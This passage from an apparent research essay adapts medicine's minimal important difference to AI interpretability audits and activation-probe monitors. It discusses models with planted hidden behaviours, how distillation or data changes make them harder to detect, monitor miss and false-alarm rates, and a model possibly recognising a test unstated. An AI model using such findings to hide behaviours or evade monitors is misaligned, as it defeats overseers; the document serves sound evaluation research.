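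Thresholds also depend on the patient group and on the direction of change. Kawahara and colleagues estimated the MID for a worsening in role function, the ability to work and pursue hobbies, at 17 points for Japanese patients with breast cancer. An earlier study of mostly European patients estimated it at 6. The gap may arise because people in different countries judge their own health differently, or because the earlier study relied on clinicians' ratings as anchors while the Japanese study included patients' own ratings. The two studies gave similar thresholds for differences between two treatment groups, so an MID may hold across patient groups for one purpose and not for another.

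Clinicians can deal with this by using a separate threshold for each level of severity, as Bauer-Staeb and colleagues recommend, or by expressing the threshold as a percentage. *Pain relief that matters to patients*, a review of studies on acute pain, found that in seven of nine studies the threshold in points depended on the initial level of pain, while the threshold as a percentage depended on it less or not at all. But percentage thresholds can also differ between groups of patients. For another depression questionnaire, *Group music therapy with songwriting for adult patients with long-term depression* quotes a threshold of 17.5% for depressed patients in general and 32% for those with longer-lasting depression that has not responded to antidepressants.

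Researchers can also use several anchors and publish a range instead of a single number, as de Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006) describe in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*. If the results are similar enough, researchers can combine them into one value, for instance by weighting anchors more heavily when they correlate more strongly with the score, as Kawahara and colleagues did. Barbosa-Silva and colleagues planned to find a single value for each incontinence questionnaire in their review, but gave up because the anchors and patients differed too much between studies.

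For interpretability, the closest equivalent of a patient group is a kind of target model, such as models that learned a behaviour in the same way. The percentage approach resembles judging a gain by the share of the residual it removes. That measure might make gains from different starting scores easier to compare, but it would not help if some kinds of model are harder to audit.

### The traces that narrow training leaves

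Researchers usually plant a behaviour by finetuning a model on a large amount of data about one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this makes the behaviour unusually easy to discover. They ran 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text through each model before and after it was finetuned, and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. They translated this difference into words and added it to the model's activations as it generated text. A model trained on false facts about baking cakes produced words such as "culinary".

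Minder and colleagues tested 33 models with planted behaviours. An AI agent given these results and allowed to send each model five prompts identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Removing the difference from the three finetuned models tested made all of them worse at predicting their finetuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text. Broad finetuning, of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. A fault that arises during a developer's normal training may therefore be much harder to find.

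Strong traces could bias an MID in either direction. If they let auditors find the planted behaviour in 95% of audits with a mediocre tool, a better tool could add at most 5 percentage points, and researchers might wrongly conclude that better scores don't matter. With weaker tools, a small gain in score might reveal an obvious trace but not a subtle natural fault, which would make the MID too low.

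Mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data made the traces much weaker, even at one part in ten. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad subject. The models also tended to learn the false facts less well, so weaker behaviour may explain some of the drop.

### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated the strength of a behaviour from the way a model learned it. They trained 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless habits: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They taught each habit using example conversations, documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, with and without unrelated data. In a more realistic version, they altered or added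 less than 2.5% of the data in one stage of a model's original training.

The training was adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, mostly to within 6 percentage points. AuditBench also found differences between training methods, but did not control for how often models showed the habit. For most of the models, an AI investigator that read only ordinary outputs rarely identified the habit, so any success with an interpretability tool came mainly from the tool.

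Success still varied widely, and the more realistic training usually produced some of the hardest models to interpret. Distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of one that already has the habit, also made the habit harder to find, especially when the first model had learned it from pairs of answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the first model's answers sound natural, so the new model picks up the habit without the odd style of the original training data.

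The table uses their results for activation oracles, which are language models that describe activations in words. The last column shows how much a tool's score would have to rise to add 5 percentage points of success, assuming the slope of 4.2 per unit from the earlier invented example.

| How the model learned the habit | Success with activation oracles | Gain in score needed (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
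| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% | 0.05 |
| Distillation, all methods | 16.3% | 0.08 |
| Changes to the original training data | 10.8% | 0.10 |
| Distillation from models trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% | 0.16 |

The MID more than triples from the top row to the bottom only because success starts from a lower level. The slope might also differ between kinds of model, which could widen or narrow the gap. Szablewski and colleagues did not vary the quality of any tool, so their results can't show whether it does either.

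They did find that the ranking of training methods, from easiest to hardest to interpret, changed with the habit, the tool and the underlying model. So one tool's advantage over another probably depends on how the target model learned its behaviour. A study that used a single training method could recommend both the wrong tool and the wrong MID for models trained in other ways.

Their results also cast doubt on mixing in unrelated data as a way to make planted behaviours realistic. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the planted behaviour clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. One of the added datasets contained many duplicates, which may have affected the result.

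The differences probably don't come from chance in training, since changing the order of the training data had little effect, though the researchers tested this only on the cake models. A more serious limitation is that all the models had only about a billion parameters and their habits were harmless. Larger models with dangerous behaviours might show a different pattern. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many ways, including distilled ones, and matching those models on how strongly they show the behaviour.

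### Explaining behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. Their method, CHIVE, starts with prompts taken mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots. The target model answers each prompt 30 times, and another AI model looks for unexpected behaviour in the answers. An AI agent then investigates the cause by editing the prompt, collecting new answers and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. Each investigation costs about $2, excluding the cost of running the target model.

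In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a short function in 26 of 30 answers. The function, `randomNum(max, min)`, multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` gives a number from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had apparently caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction test. An AI predictor reads the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They compared predictors that saw only the conversation with predictors that could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

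### Deciding in advance what counts as an effect

An edit counted as effective if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 points, and as ineffective if it changed the rate by 15 points or fewer. The researchers left out the edits in between.

The gap between 15 and 50 points makes the labels less sensitive to noise. If a behaviour occurs half the time, two batches of 30 answers can easily differ by up to about 25 points by chance. A change of 50 points is therefore almost certainly real, while a change of 15 could be chance or a modest real effect but is unlikely to reflect an effect as large as 50.

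An MID study could likewise define a successful audit before comparing tools. These thresholds make the test clear, but they don't show that a 50-point change matters. They also exclude some important cases. A behaviour that occurs 30% of the time can't fall by 50 points, so even an edit that eliminates it doesn't count as effective. The study applied its thresholds only to the outcome and set no minimum for how much a tool had to improve the predictions.

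### Three tools without uplift

The table shows the AUROC of three predictors on 1,294 edits for Gemma. AUROC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen effective edit than to a randomly chosen ineffective one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
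| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. With Opus as the predictor, the tools also didn't help on a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues varied how many times the Opus predictor could use each tool and how much output it got per use. The largest gain was 0.004, which was within the noise and too small to affect the choice of tool. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings, without success.

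The tools reversed Opus's answer on 8% to 16% of the edits, usually to a prediction of no effect. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on effective edits and rose from 74% to 81% on ineffective ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Researchers who used changed decisions as their anchor, without checking whether the decisions were right, would have concluded that the NLA was useful.

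In one case where the NLA misled the predictor, a user asked Gemma about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

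### Why tools that find planted behaviours may not help here

When a behaviour is planted, its subject often appears in the activations even though it is absent from the prompt, so an auditor can look for anything out of place. In the CHIVE cases, the cause is usually in the prompt, and the predictor needs to know whether that part of the prompt produces the behaviour. The tools rarely show this. Karvonen and colleagues examined the NLA's output for 479 effective edits and found an explicit causal claim in only three (0.6%). Vaguer hints were common but added almost nothing to what the conversation already showed.

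Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read activations but not change them or edit the prompt, because editing the prompt would reveal the answer and changing activations could nearly reveal it. This rule excludes methods such as the subtraction that uncovered misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody had planted that misbehaviour, so CHIVE's result doesn't show that interpretability fails on natural behaviours in general. Some effects may also be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how much better the tools could have done.

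The prediction task is a proxy, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. Interpretability matters most when no such check exists, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues consider failure on the easier task a bad sign for the harder ones. The concern is reasonable, but a model's unstated suspicion is not in the prompt, so a tool that reads activations might add more in that case.

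Another defence of the tools is that they are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with four cases in which an NLA had helped researchers explain a model's behaviour. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour without its cause and asked for five possible explanations. In every case, the NLA's explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Karvonen and colleagues knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier. They also accept that tools could suggest useful ideas when an auditor is looking for an unknown planted behaviour.

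The value of an explanation can also depend on who reads it. In a separate experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to several predictors. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which already did well from the conversation alone. The same tool could therefore have opposite effects on weak and strong auditors, in which case no single MID would cover both.

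CHIVE gives some reason to doubt that an MID calibrated on planted behaviours applies elsewhere, but it does not show that the MID fails. Karvonen and colleagues did not compare any tool across a range of quality, so a much better version might still have helped. They did train further activation oracles for Qwen3-8B, but these did no better than the original one. CHIVE also differs from an ordinary audit in both its behaviours, which are natural, and its task, which is to predict a cause instead of finding a hidden behaviour. Researchers could separate the effects of these two differences by running the same prediction test on models with planted behaviours. If the tools helped there, whether a behaviour is natural or planted would probably explain much of the difference in results. If they didn't, an MID based on finding hidden behaviours might not apply to questions about causes, even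 on the models used to estimate it.

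## How error costs and rare events set the size that matters

Even for a single model, the smallest gain that matters depends on the decision the score informs. This is clearest for monitors because their mistakes are easy to count. A monitor that misses a harmful request lets the user get harmful help, while one that flags a harmless request wastes a reviewer's time or gets a legitimate user blocked. These mistakes are rarely equally harmful, and harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones.

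Most monitors that use a model's activations are probes. A probe gives each interaction a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which a score triggers an alarm. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of harmful interactions the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless interactions it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

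### Ten harmful interactions in a million

Suppose a service handles a million interactions a day, 10 of them harmful. A monitor with a 0.1% false positive rate raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. If it detects 60% of the harmful interactions, it also raises 6 correct alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 170 is correct.

Raising detection from 60% to 70% catches one more harmful interaction a day, while halving the false positive rate avoids 500 unnecessary reviews. The gain in detection is better if one missed case is worse than those 500 reviews, which take about 42 hours at five minutes each. An operator might accept that much work to stop an attack on a hospital's network, but not to stop one rude message. If 1,000 of the million interactions were harmful, the same gain in detection would catch 100 more of them. It would then be the better choice if one missed case were worse than five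 unnecessary reviews.

Test sets can hide this problem because they usually contain a much larger share of harmful cases than real traffic. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for the company Reflection AI on 6,282 recorded sessions with AI agents, 45% of which contained something harmful. At a strict threshold, the probe detected 80.2% of the harmful sessions and flagged 0.98% of the harmless ones, so more than 98% of its alarms were correct. If only 10 sessions in a million were harmful, the same rates would produce about 8 correct alarms and 9,800 false ones.

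Base rates also differ between kinds of harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refuses 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. These make up 0.05% and 5.93% of real queries, so the model would answer about 11 self-harm requests and 9,000 sexual ones per million queries. (The paper prints about 1,200 for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.)

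Raising the refusal rate by one percentage point would prevent 5 answers per million about self-harm and 593 with sexual content. The two gains would be equally important only if an answer about self-harm did about 120 times as much damage as one with sexual content. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity.

### Equal gains in AUROC

Papers on probes often report AUROC, which for a monitor is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful interaction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It summarises performance at every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use. Even a high AUROC, such as 0.95, doesn't show how many harmful interactions the monitor catches at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

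Answering that takes an assumption about how the scores are distributed. A common one is that harmless and harmful interactions both have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation but different averages. Then

detection rate = Φ( √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For an AUROC of 0.95, the two averages are 2.33 standard deviations apart. To flag only 0.1% of harmless interactions, the operator has to put the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the harmless average. That is 0.76 standard deviations above the harmful average, and only 22% of harmful interactions score so high.

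| AUROC | Detection at 0.1% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.96 | 27% | 56% | 80% |
| 0.98 | 43% | 72% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 58% | 83% | 95% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, raising AUROC from 0.95 to 0.96 adds about 5 percentage points to the detection rate, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 15. At a false positive rate of 5%, the two increases improve detection by about the same amount. A minimal important difference (MID) for AUROC would therefore depend on both the starting score and the false positive rate that the operator can tolerate.

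*Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that 32 labelled examples from a probe's deployment setting raised its mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 examples raised it above 0.97. If the probe's scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, the detection rate at 0.1% false positives would rise from 12% to 19% and then to 33%, so the second AUROC gain of 0.03 would increase detection by twice as much as the first.

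Real scores may not fit this assumption, and the estimated detection rate can then be far off. If the AUROC stays at 0.95 but the scores of harmful interactions vary twice as much as those of harmless ones, detection at a 0.1% false positive rate is 62% instead of 22%. If the harmful scores vary half as much, detection is 0.6%. Researchers who want to help operators should therefore measure detection directly at a low false positive rate.

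Alfano and colleagues' results show that the two measures can rank monitors differently. On a set of single requests about cybersecurity, their probe had an AUROC of 0.962, the highest of the monitors they compared. But when they counted only false positive rates below 10%, three language models that judged the text of the requests did better than the probe. Some of these differences were small enough to be noise. Still, an operator who chose by AUROC could have picked a worse monitor for a service where false alarms must be rare.

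### Probes in production

Developers already use probes to screen real traffic, mostly because probes reuse activations the monitored model has already computed and so add little computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation.

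In most of these systems, a probe flags suspicious exchanges and a classifier that uses more computing checks them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a system of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the whole system refused 0.05%. On a million exchanges a day, that would be 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. A small language model can do that many checks, though people could not. Because a false alarm at this stage uses only a little computing time, the operator can accept a higher false positive rate so that the probe catches far more harmful exchanges.

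OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's internal use of its models. Probes come first, then a model that reviews their alarms, then an investigating agent, then a further automated investigation, and finally people. A layered design also suits tools that Lindsey considers not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

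A probe can save enough computing power to justify a slightly worse error rate. An earlier Anthropic system with two stages but no probe refused 0.036% of production traffic and used 27.8% as much computing power as the company's previous generation of classifiers. The system with the probe used 3.5%. If the two systems' refusal rates can be compared directly, switching to the probe adds 140 refusals per million exchanges and cuts computing to about an eighth. Some of the extra refusals may have been correct.

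Alfano and colleagues give detection rates at two thresholds, set so that a monitor would flag at most 1% or 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set. The table compares their probe with three language models they prompted to do the same job. A passage is one request, action or explanation within a session.

| Monitor | Harmful sessions detected, 1% setting | Harmful sessions, 5% setting | Harmful passages detected, 1% setting | Harmful passages, 5% setting |
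|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 80.2% | 94.1% | 65.0% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 73.3% | 90.7% | 36.8% | 60.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.9% | 92.6% | 27.7% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 40.1% | 85.8% | 13.9% | 52.0% |

The probe's lead over Kimi K3 ranges from 1.5 to 37 points. An operator who sends whole sessions to reviewers and can accept the 5% setting would gain almost nothing from the probe's better detection, because its lead there is only 1.5 points, which could be noise. Interrupting an agent as it does something harmful requires finding the right passage, and the probe leads by at least 20 points on that task.

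Three differences between the detectors affect these comparisons. DeepSeek's model gave whole-number scores with many ties, so at the 1% setting it flagged only 0.46% of harmless sessions and might have detected more with a finer scale. The thresholds limited false alarms per session rather than per passage, and at the 5% setting the probe flagged 10.8% of harmless passages while Kimi K3 flagged 7.2%, which accounts for some of the probe's lead on passages. The researchers also trained the probe on about a million labelled passages but gave the language models only instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of using activations.

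The probe's overhead also depends on whether an operator measures total output, output per processor or waiting time. With the probe on its own graphics processor, the monitored model's output fell by only 0.6% with 64 users at once. But this took five processors instead of four, so output per processor fell by about 20%. When the probe shared one of the four, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

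### The smallest gain worth paying for

An operator can combine all of this in one formula for expected net benefit per day:

net benefit = N · π · TPR · B − N · (1 − π) · FPR · C − K

N is the number of interactions, and π is the share that are harmful. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. B is the value of catching one harmful interaction, minus the cost of reviewing it. C is the cost of one false alarm, and K is the daily cost of running the monitor.

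Replacing one monitor with another is worthwhile if the net benefit rises. Writing Δ for the new value minus the old and rearranging gives the smallest worthwhile gain in detection:

smallest worthwhile ΔTPR = [ ΔK + N · (1 − π) · ΔFPR · C ] / ( N · π · B )

Suppose again that 10 of a million daily interactions are harmful. Catching one is worth $10,000, a false alarm costs $5, and a new monitor costs $5,000 a day more than the old one. Catching all 10 would be worth $100,000 a day, so if both monitors have the same false positive rate, the new one has to raise the detection rate by at least 5,000 / 100,000, or 5 percentage points. The earlier logistic example assumed this 5-point requirement, but here it follows from the costs. If the new monitor also halves the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, it saves $2,500 a day in reviews and needs only a 2.5-point gain in detection. If it raises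 the false positive rate to 0.15%, it needs a 7.5-point gain.

If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the 5-point gain in detection can also be converted into an MID for AUROC. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, AUROC must rise by 0.051 from a starting value of 0.85, by 0.011 from 0.95 and by 0.004 from 0.98. A rise from 0.85 to 0.88 would not be worth the money, because it would raise detection only from about 5% to 8%. A rise from 0.95 to 0.98 would be well worth the money, because it would add about 20 points.

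The formula also applies to choosing a threshold. When Alfano and colleagues moved their probe from the 1% to the 5% setting, it detected 13.9 percentage points more of the harmful sessions and flagged 4.46 percentage points more of the harmless ones. Each extra detection would come with about 32,000 extra false alarms if 10 in a million sessions were harmful, and about 32 if 1% were.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* includes error costs in the main score that the Gemini researchers used to choose thresholds and compare monitors. The score gives false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. With one test set of each kind, a rise of 1 percentage point in false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as a rise of 10 points in missed attacks. These weights implicitly assume a base rate, because the number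 of false alarms treated as equal to one missed attack depends on how common attacks are. That number is 10,000 if there are 10 attacks in a million interactions, and 100 if there are 1,000.

The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but changed it because too many attacks got through. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest error of 16 monitors with a weight of 5, but came eighth of 15, behind six probes, with a weight of 1. This is partly because the researchers could adjust the probes' thresholds to suit the weights, while Flash only answered yes or no. A weight of 1 also put one probe level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the probe missed 92% of attacks in very long prompts and Pro missed 13%. The error bars were wide, so the exact ranks are not reliable, but the example shows that the weight given to missed attacks can change which monitor is better on the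 same traffic.

The probes were more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than the language models. Combining the two gave the best results. Sending fewer than a tenth of prompts to Flash gave a lower estimated error than using either Flash or the probe alone, though the error bars were again wide. For an operator who already has a good probe, what matters is how much a language model improves results on the few prompts where the probe is uncertain.

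### Reading a result against the threshold

Medicine has a similar idea, the smallest worthwhile effect, which is the smallest benefit that justifies a treatment's costs, risks and inconvenience. This threshold can be very different for a tablet and a major operation that treat the same condition, even if patients would notice the same improvement from both.

Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, gives examples from heart disease and cancer. In a trial that measures deaths from heart disease, a 5% relative reduction in risk would generally not change practice, while a 20% reduction would. In heart failure, where deaths and other serious events are more common, 15% may be enough. Cancer drugs often have to meet a higher standard because they are so toxic. The threshold falls when the event is more common and rises when the treatment does more damage,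 as in the formula for monitors.

Tanboga then sorts trial results into six categories by comparing the 95% confidence interval with zero effect and with the MID, which researchers should set before they collect data. The table applies these categories to invented tests of a new monitor, with an MID of 5 points in either direction. The old monitor detects 60% of harmful cases, and each monitor has its own set of test cases.

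| Change in detection | Harmful cases per monitor | 95% confidence interval | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 points | 2,000 | +7.1 to +12.9 | Positive |
| +10 points | 200 | +0.7 to +19.3 | Better, but by an uncertain amount |
| +1 point | 2,000 | −2.0 to +4.0 | Neutral: no important difference |
| +1 point | 200 | −8.6 to +10.6 | Inconclusive |
| −3 points | 2,000 | −6.1 to +0.1 | Negative: no important benefit, possible harm |
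| −10 points | 2,000 | −13.1 to −6.9 | Harmful |

Three of these results are not statistically significant, and a paper might describe them all as "no significant difference". But the neutral result shows that the operator can safely choose the cheaper monitor, while the inconclusive one shows only that the test was too small. Tanboga cites a finding that, when medical trials have no significant result, more than half of their abstracts claim "no difference" or "no benefit".

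The requirement for a positive result is strict. One of Tanboga's own "positive" examples has an interval from a 9% to a 26% reduction in risk, only part of which exceeds the 20% threshold used elsewhere in the guide. An operator who can easily switch back to the old monitor might reasonably accept weaker evidence.

Rare events make precise tests hard to run. With 10 harmful interactions a day, collecting 2,000 of them from real traffic would take 200 days, even if reviewers found every one. Researchers therefore use artificial or specially collected cases, which may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

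Confirming a low false positive rate also takes a large test. At the 1% setting, each of the three language models in Alfano and colleagues' study flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. The 95% confidence interval for each model's false positive rate still extends to 0.12%, or 1,200 false alarms per million harmless sessions. Lowering that upper limit to 0.01% would take about 38,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

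### When harms and base rates are unknown

Operators seldom know how many harmful interactions a monitor misses or how much damage those interactions do. They have to guess these inputs to the formula, so its result can look more precise than it is. Deciding without the formula requires the same guesses, because anyone who sets a threshold implicitly trades misses against false alarms. A sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation over a range of plausible values, shows whether the guesses matter.

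The table shows the smallest gain in detection that would justify the monitor's extra cost of $5,000 a day, assuming the same false positive rate as before.

| Harmful interactions a day | $1,000 per missed case | $10,000 | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never worthwhile | 50 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 50 points | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |

If the new monitor adds 10 points, it is worth buying in six of the nine cases. The decision depends on whether harmful interactions would do more than $50,000 of damage a day if nothing stopped them, so the operator doesn't need to know the base rate and the harm separately. If every plausible estimate of the damage is above that figure, more research on the base rate would not change the decision. If the estimates fall on both sides, the next step is to find out whether the damage exceeds $50,000 a day.

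The choice between better detection and fewer false alarms has a similar break-even point. At one harmful interaction a day, raising the detection rate by 10 percentage points is worth more than avoiding 500 false alarms a day if one missed case is worse than 5,000 reviews. That threshold falls to 500 reviews at 10 harmful interactions a day and 50 reviews at 100 a day.

The analysis should also vary the false positive rate, because it depends on the traffic. At the 1% setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.09% of the harmless coding sessions but 1.32% of harmless sessions from their deployment data. In a million harmless sessions, those rates would produce 900 and 13,200 false alarms.

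Average harm can also be misleading when a few cases are catastrophic. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 harmful interactions cause $1,000 of damage and one causes $10 million. The average is about $11,000, and more than 90% of it comes from the worst case. A new monitor that catches more of the ordinary cases but none of the catastrophic ones would prevent less than a tenth of the damage that the average suggests. Operators should therefore estimate detection separately for the most serious kinds of misuse, even though they will have the fewest test cases for them.

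Repeated attempts can shrink the benefit of better detection. If a harmful user makes five attempts and the operator closes the account after one correct alarm, a monitor that detects 60% of attempts stops 99.0% of such users, assuming its mistakes are independent. Raising detection to 70% increases this to 99.8%, so a gain of 10 percentage points per attempt becomes less than 1 point per user. In practice, a monitor that misses one request will often miss similar ones, so the true gain is probably larger. Users can also do damage before the first alarm, which is a reason to measure how quickly a monitor detects misuse as well as how often.

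## A study that could set a minimal important difference

Nobody has yet given the same auditor several versions of one interpretability tool, from poor to good, and measured how the auditor's success changes with the tool's score. This section proposes such a study. It could reuse existing target models and would need fewer audits than AuditBench, but more kinds of hidden behaviour.

### One tool at several quality levels

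A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a good first candidate because it has a numerical reconstruction score and researchers can save copies of it during training. Five copies, spread evenly over the range of scores, would give five quality levels. Circuits with controlled faithfulness are an alternative, but an auditor has little use for a circuit before suspecting a particular behaviour, so circuits would better suit a study of how well auditors confirm suspicions.

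Training also made the NLAs' explanations less well written, so the researchers should make at least one extra version in another way, such as by training on less data, and match its score to one of the five. If auditors do equally well with both, the score probably reflects what matters to them. If they don't, a minimal important difference (MID) from one training method would not apply to the other.

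The same auditor would use every version on every target model, with the same instructions and token limit. The audits should run in random order. As Krishnamachari explains, conditions can drift during an experiment, and a researcher who runs all of one method's trials first may mistake the drift for an effect of the method.

Besides AuditBench's 56 main target models, Sheshadri and colleagues released versions based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B. The study should add harmless models to measure false accusations, and check all the targets for accidental faults. In an early version of AuditBench, a mistake in the training data made some models add invented user replies to their answers. The fault appeared in a fifth of the transcripts the researchers sampled, so they retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

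For behaviours that nobody planted, the study could use CHIVE, in which an AI predictor judges whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The predictor would get the same five versions of the tool. Karvonen and colleagues found that a cheaper AI investigator could produce successful investigations at less than a tenth of the usual cost. Prediction is a different task from finding a hidden behaviour, so this part of the study needs its own curve and possibly its own MID.

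### A sham tool and blinded grading

Auditors may do better with a tool just because it gives them more text to think about, or worse because it distracts them. A sham tool would separate these effects from the value of the information. It could show the auditor real NLA explanations of the original model, which has no planted behaviour, in the same format and quantity. Explanations of a different planted behaviour would be a poor sham, because they could lead the auditor to look for that specific behaviour instead.

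Experiments on other kinds of explanation show why an auditor's confidence would be a bad anchor. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people solving puzzles were about equally satisfied with placebo explanations and useful ones, but scored higher with the useful ones. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of energy forecasts on AI judges. The explanations came from a method that had earned high marks for quality, but they did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. They did make the judges more confident, and a placebo control showed that the presence of text caused this, regardless of its content.

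The study also needs audits with no tool, since a tool could beat the sham and still do worse than ordinary questioning. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which people reviewed cases with and without explanations, in random order and on the same screen layout.

Whoever grades the audits should see only the auditor's final answer, with every mention of the tool removed. The grading rule should be strict. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which uses AuditBench's auditor to look for hidden preferences, counts an audit as successful only if the report names the actual preference, such as a preference for owls. A report that says only "the model seems biased" counts as a failure. The original Llama model has its own quirks, so auditors may also report real faults that nobody planted. The grader should record these separately.

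If an AI model does the grading, people should check a sample of its grades. *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, a software study by Farrag (2026), includes a useful test of whether such checkers are paying attention. Farrag reversed some of the labels the checkers saw, and in the first round they caught 46 of the 52 reversed labels.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

Before the first audit, the researchers should write down the smallest rise in success that would matter, which is 5 percentage points in the examples here. The net benefit formula can supply this figure for a monitor, but an audit will probably need a judgement by the people who act on the results. *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018) advises that the difference a medical trial is designed to detect should matter to at least one group with a stake in the result, such as patients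 or doctors, and preferably to more than one. It recommends using anchors or expert opinion to choose the difference and advises against distribution-based methods.

Farrag's study shows how to do this outside medicine. Farrag asked whether code reviewers are more likely to mention existing files outside a proposed change when the project is larger, and whether this increase is steeper for changes written by AI agents than for those written by people. Farrag set and justified a smallest effect of interest for each question. For the first, it was an odds ratio of 1.15 per tenfold increase in project size, because a smaller effect would change the share of such comments by less than one percentage point.

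Farrag froze the plan before the full analysis but did not register it publicly, and had already seen estimates from an earlier round. A minimal important difference (MID) study should register its plan publicly, because a developer promoting a new tool has a reason to choose a low threshold after seeing the results. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) tested whether AI evaluators were equivalent but declined to claim that they were, because it had not justified its equivalence limits in advance as MIDs.

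### The statistical model

Each audit either succeeds or fails, and audits of the same target model tend to have similar results. A mixed logistic model can handle both:

log( π / (1 − π) ) = β₀ + β₁·R + β₂·R·(s − s̄) + u + v + (u′ + v′)·R·(s − s̄)

π is the probability that an audit succeeds. R is 1 for the real tool and 0 for the sham, s is the tool's score on the audit's target model, and s̄ is the average score. β₁ is the advantage of a tool with an average score over the sham, and β₂ is the effect of a better score. Audits with no tool need one more term, similar to β₁.

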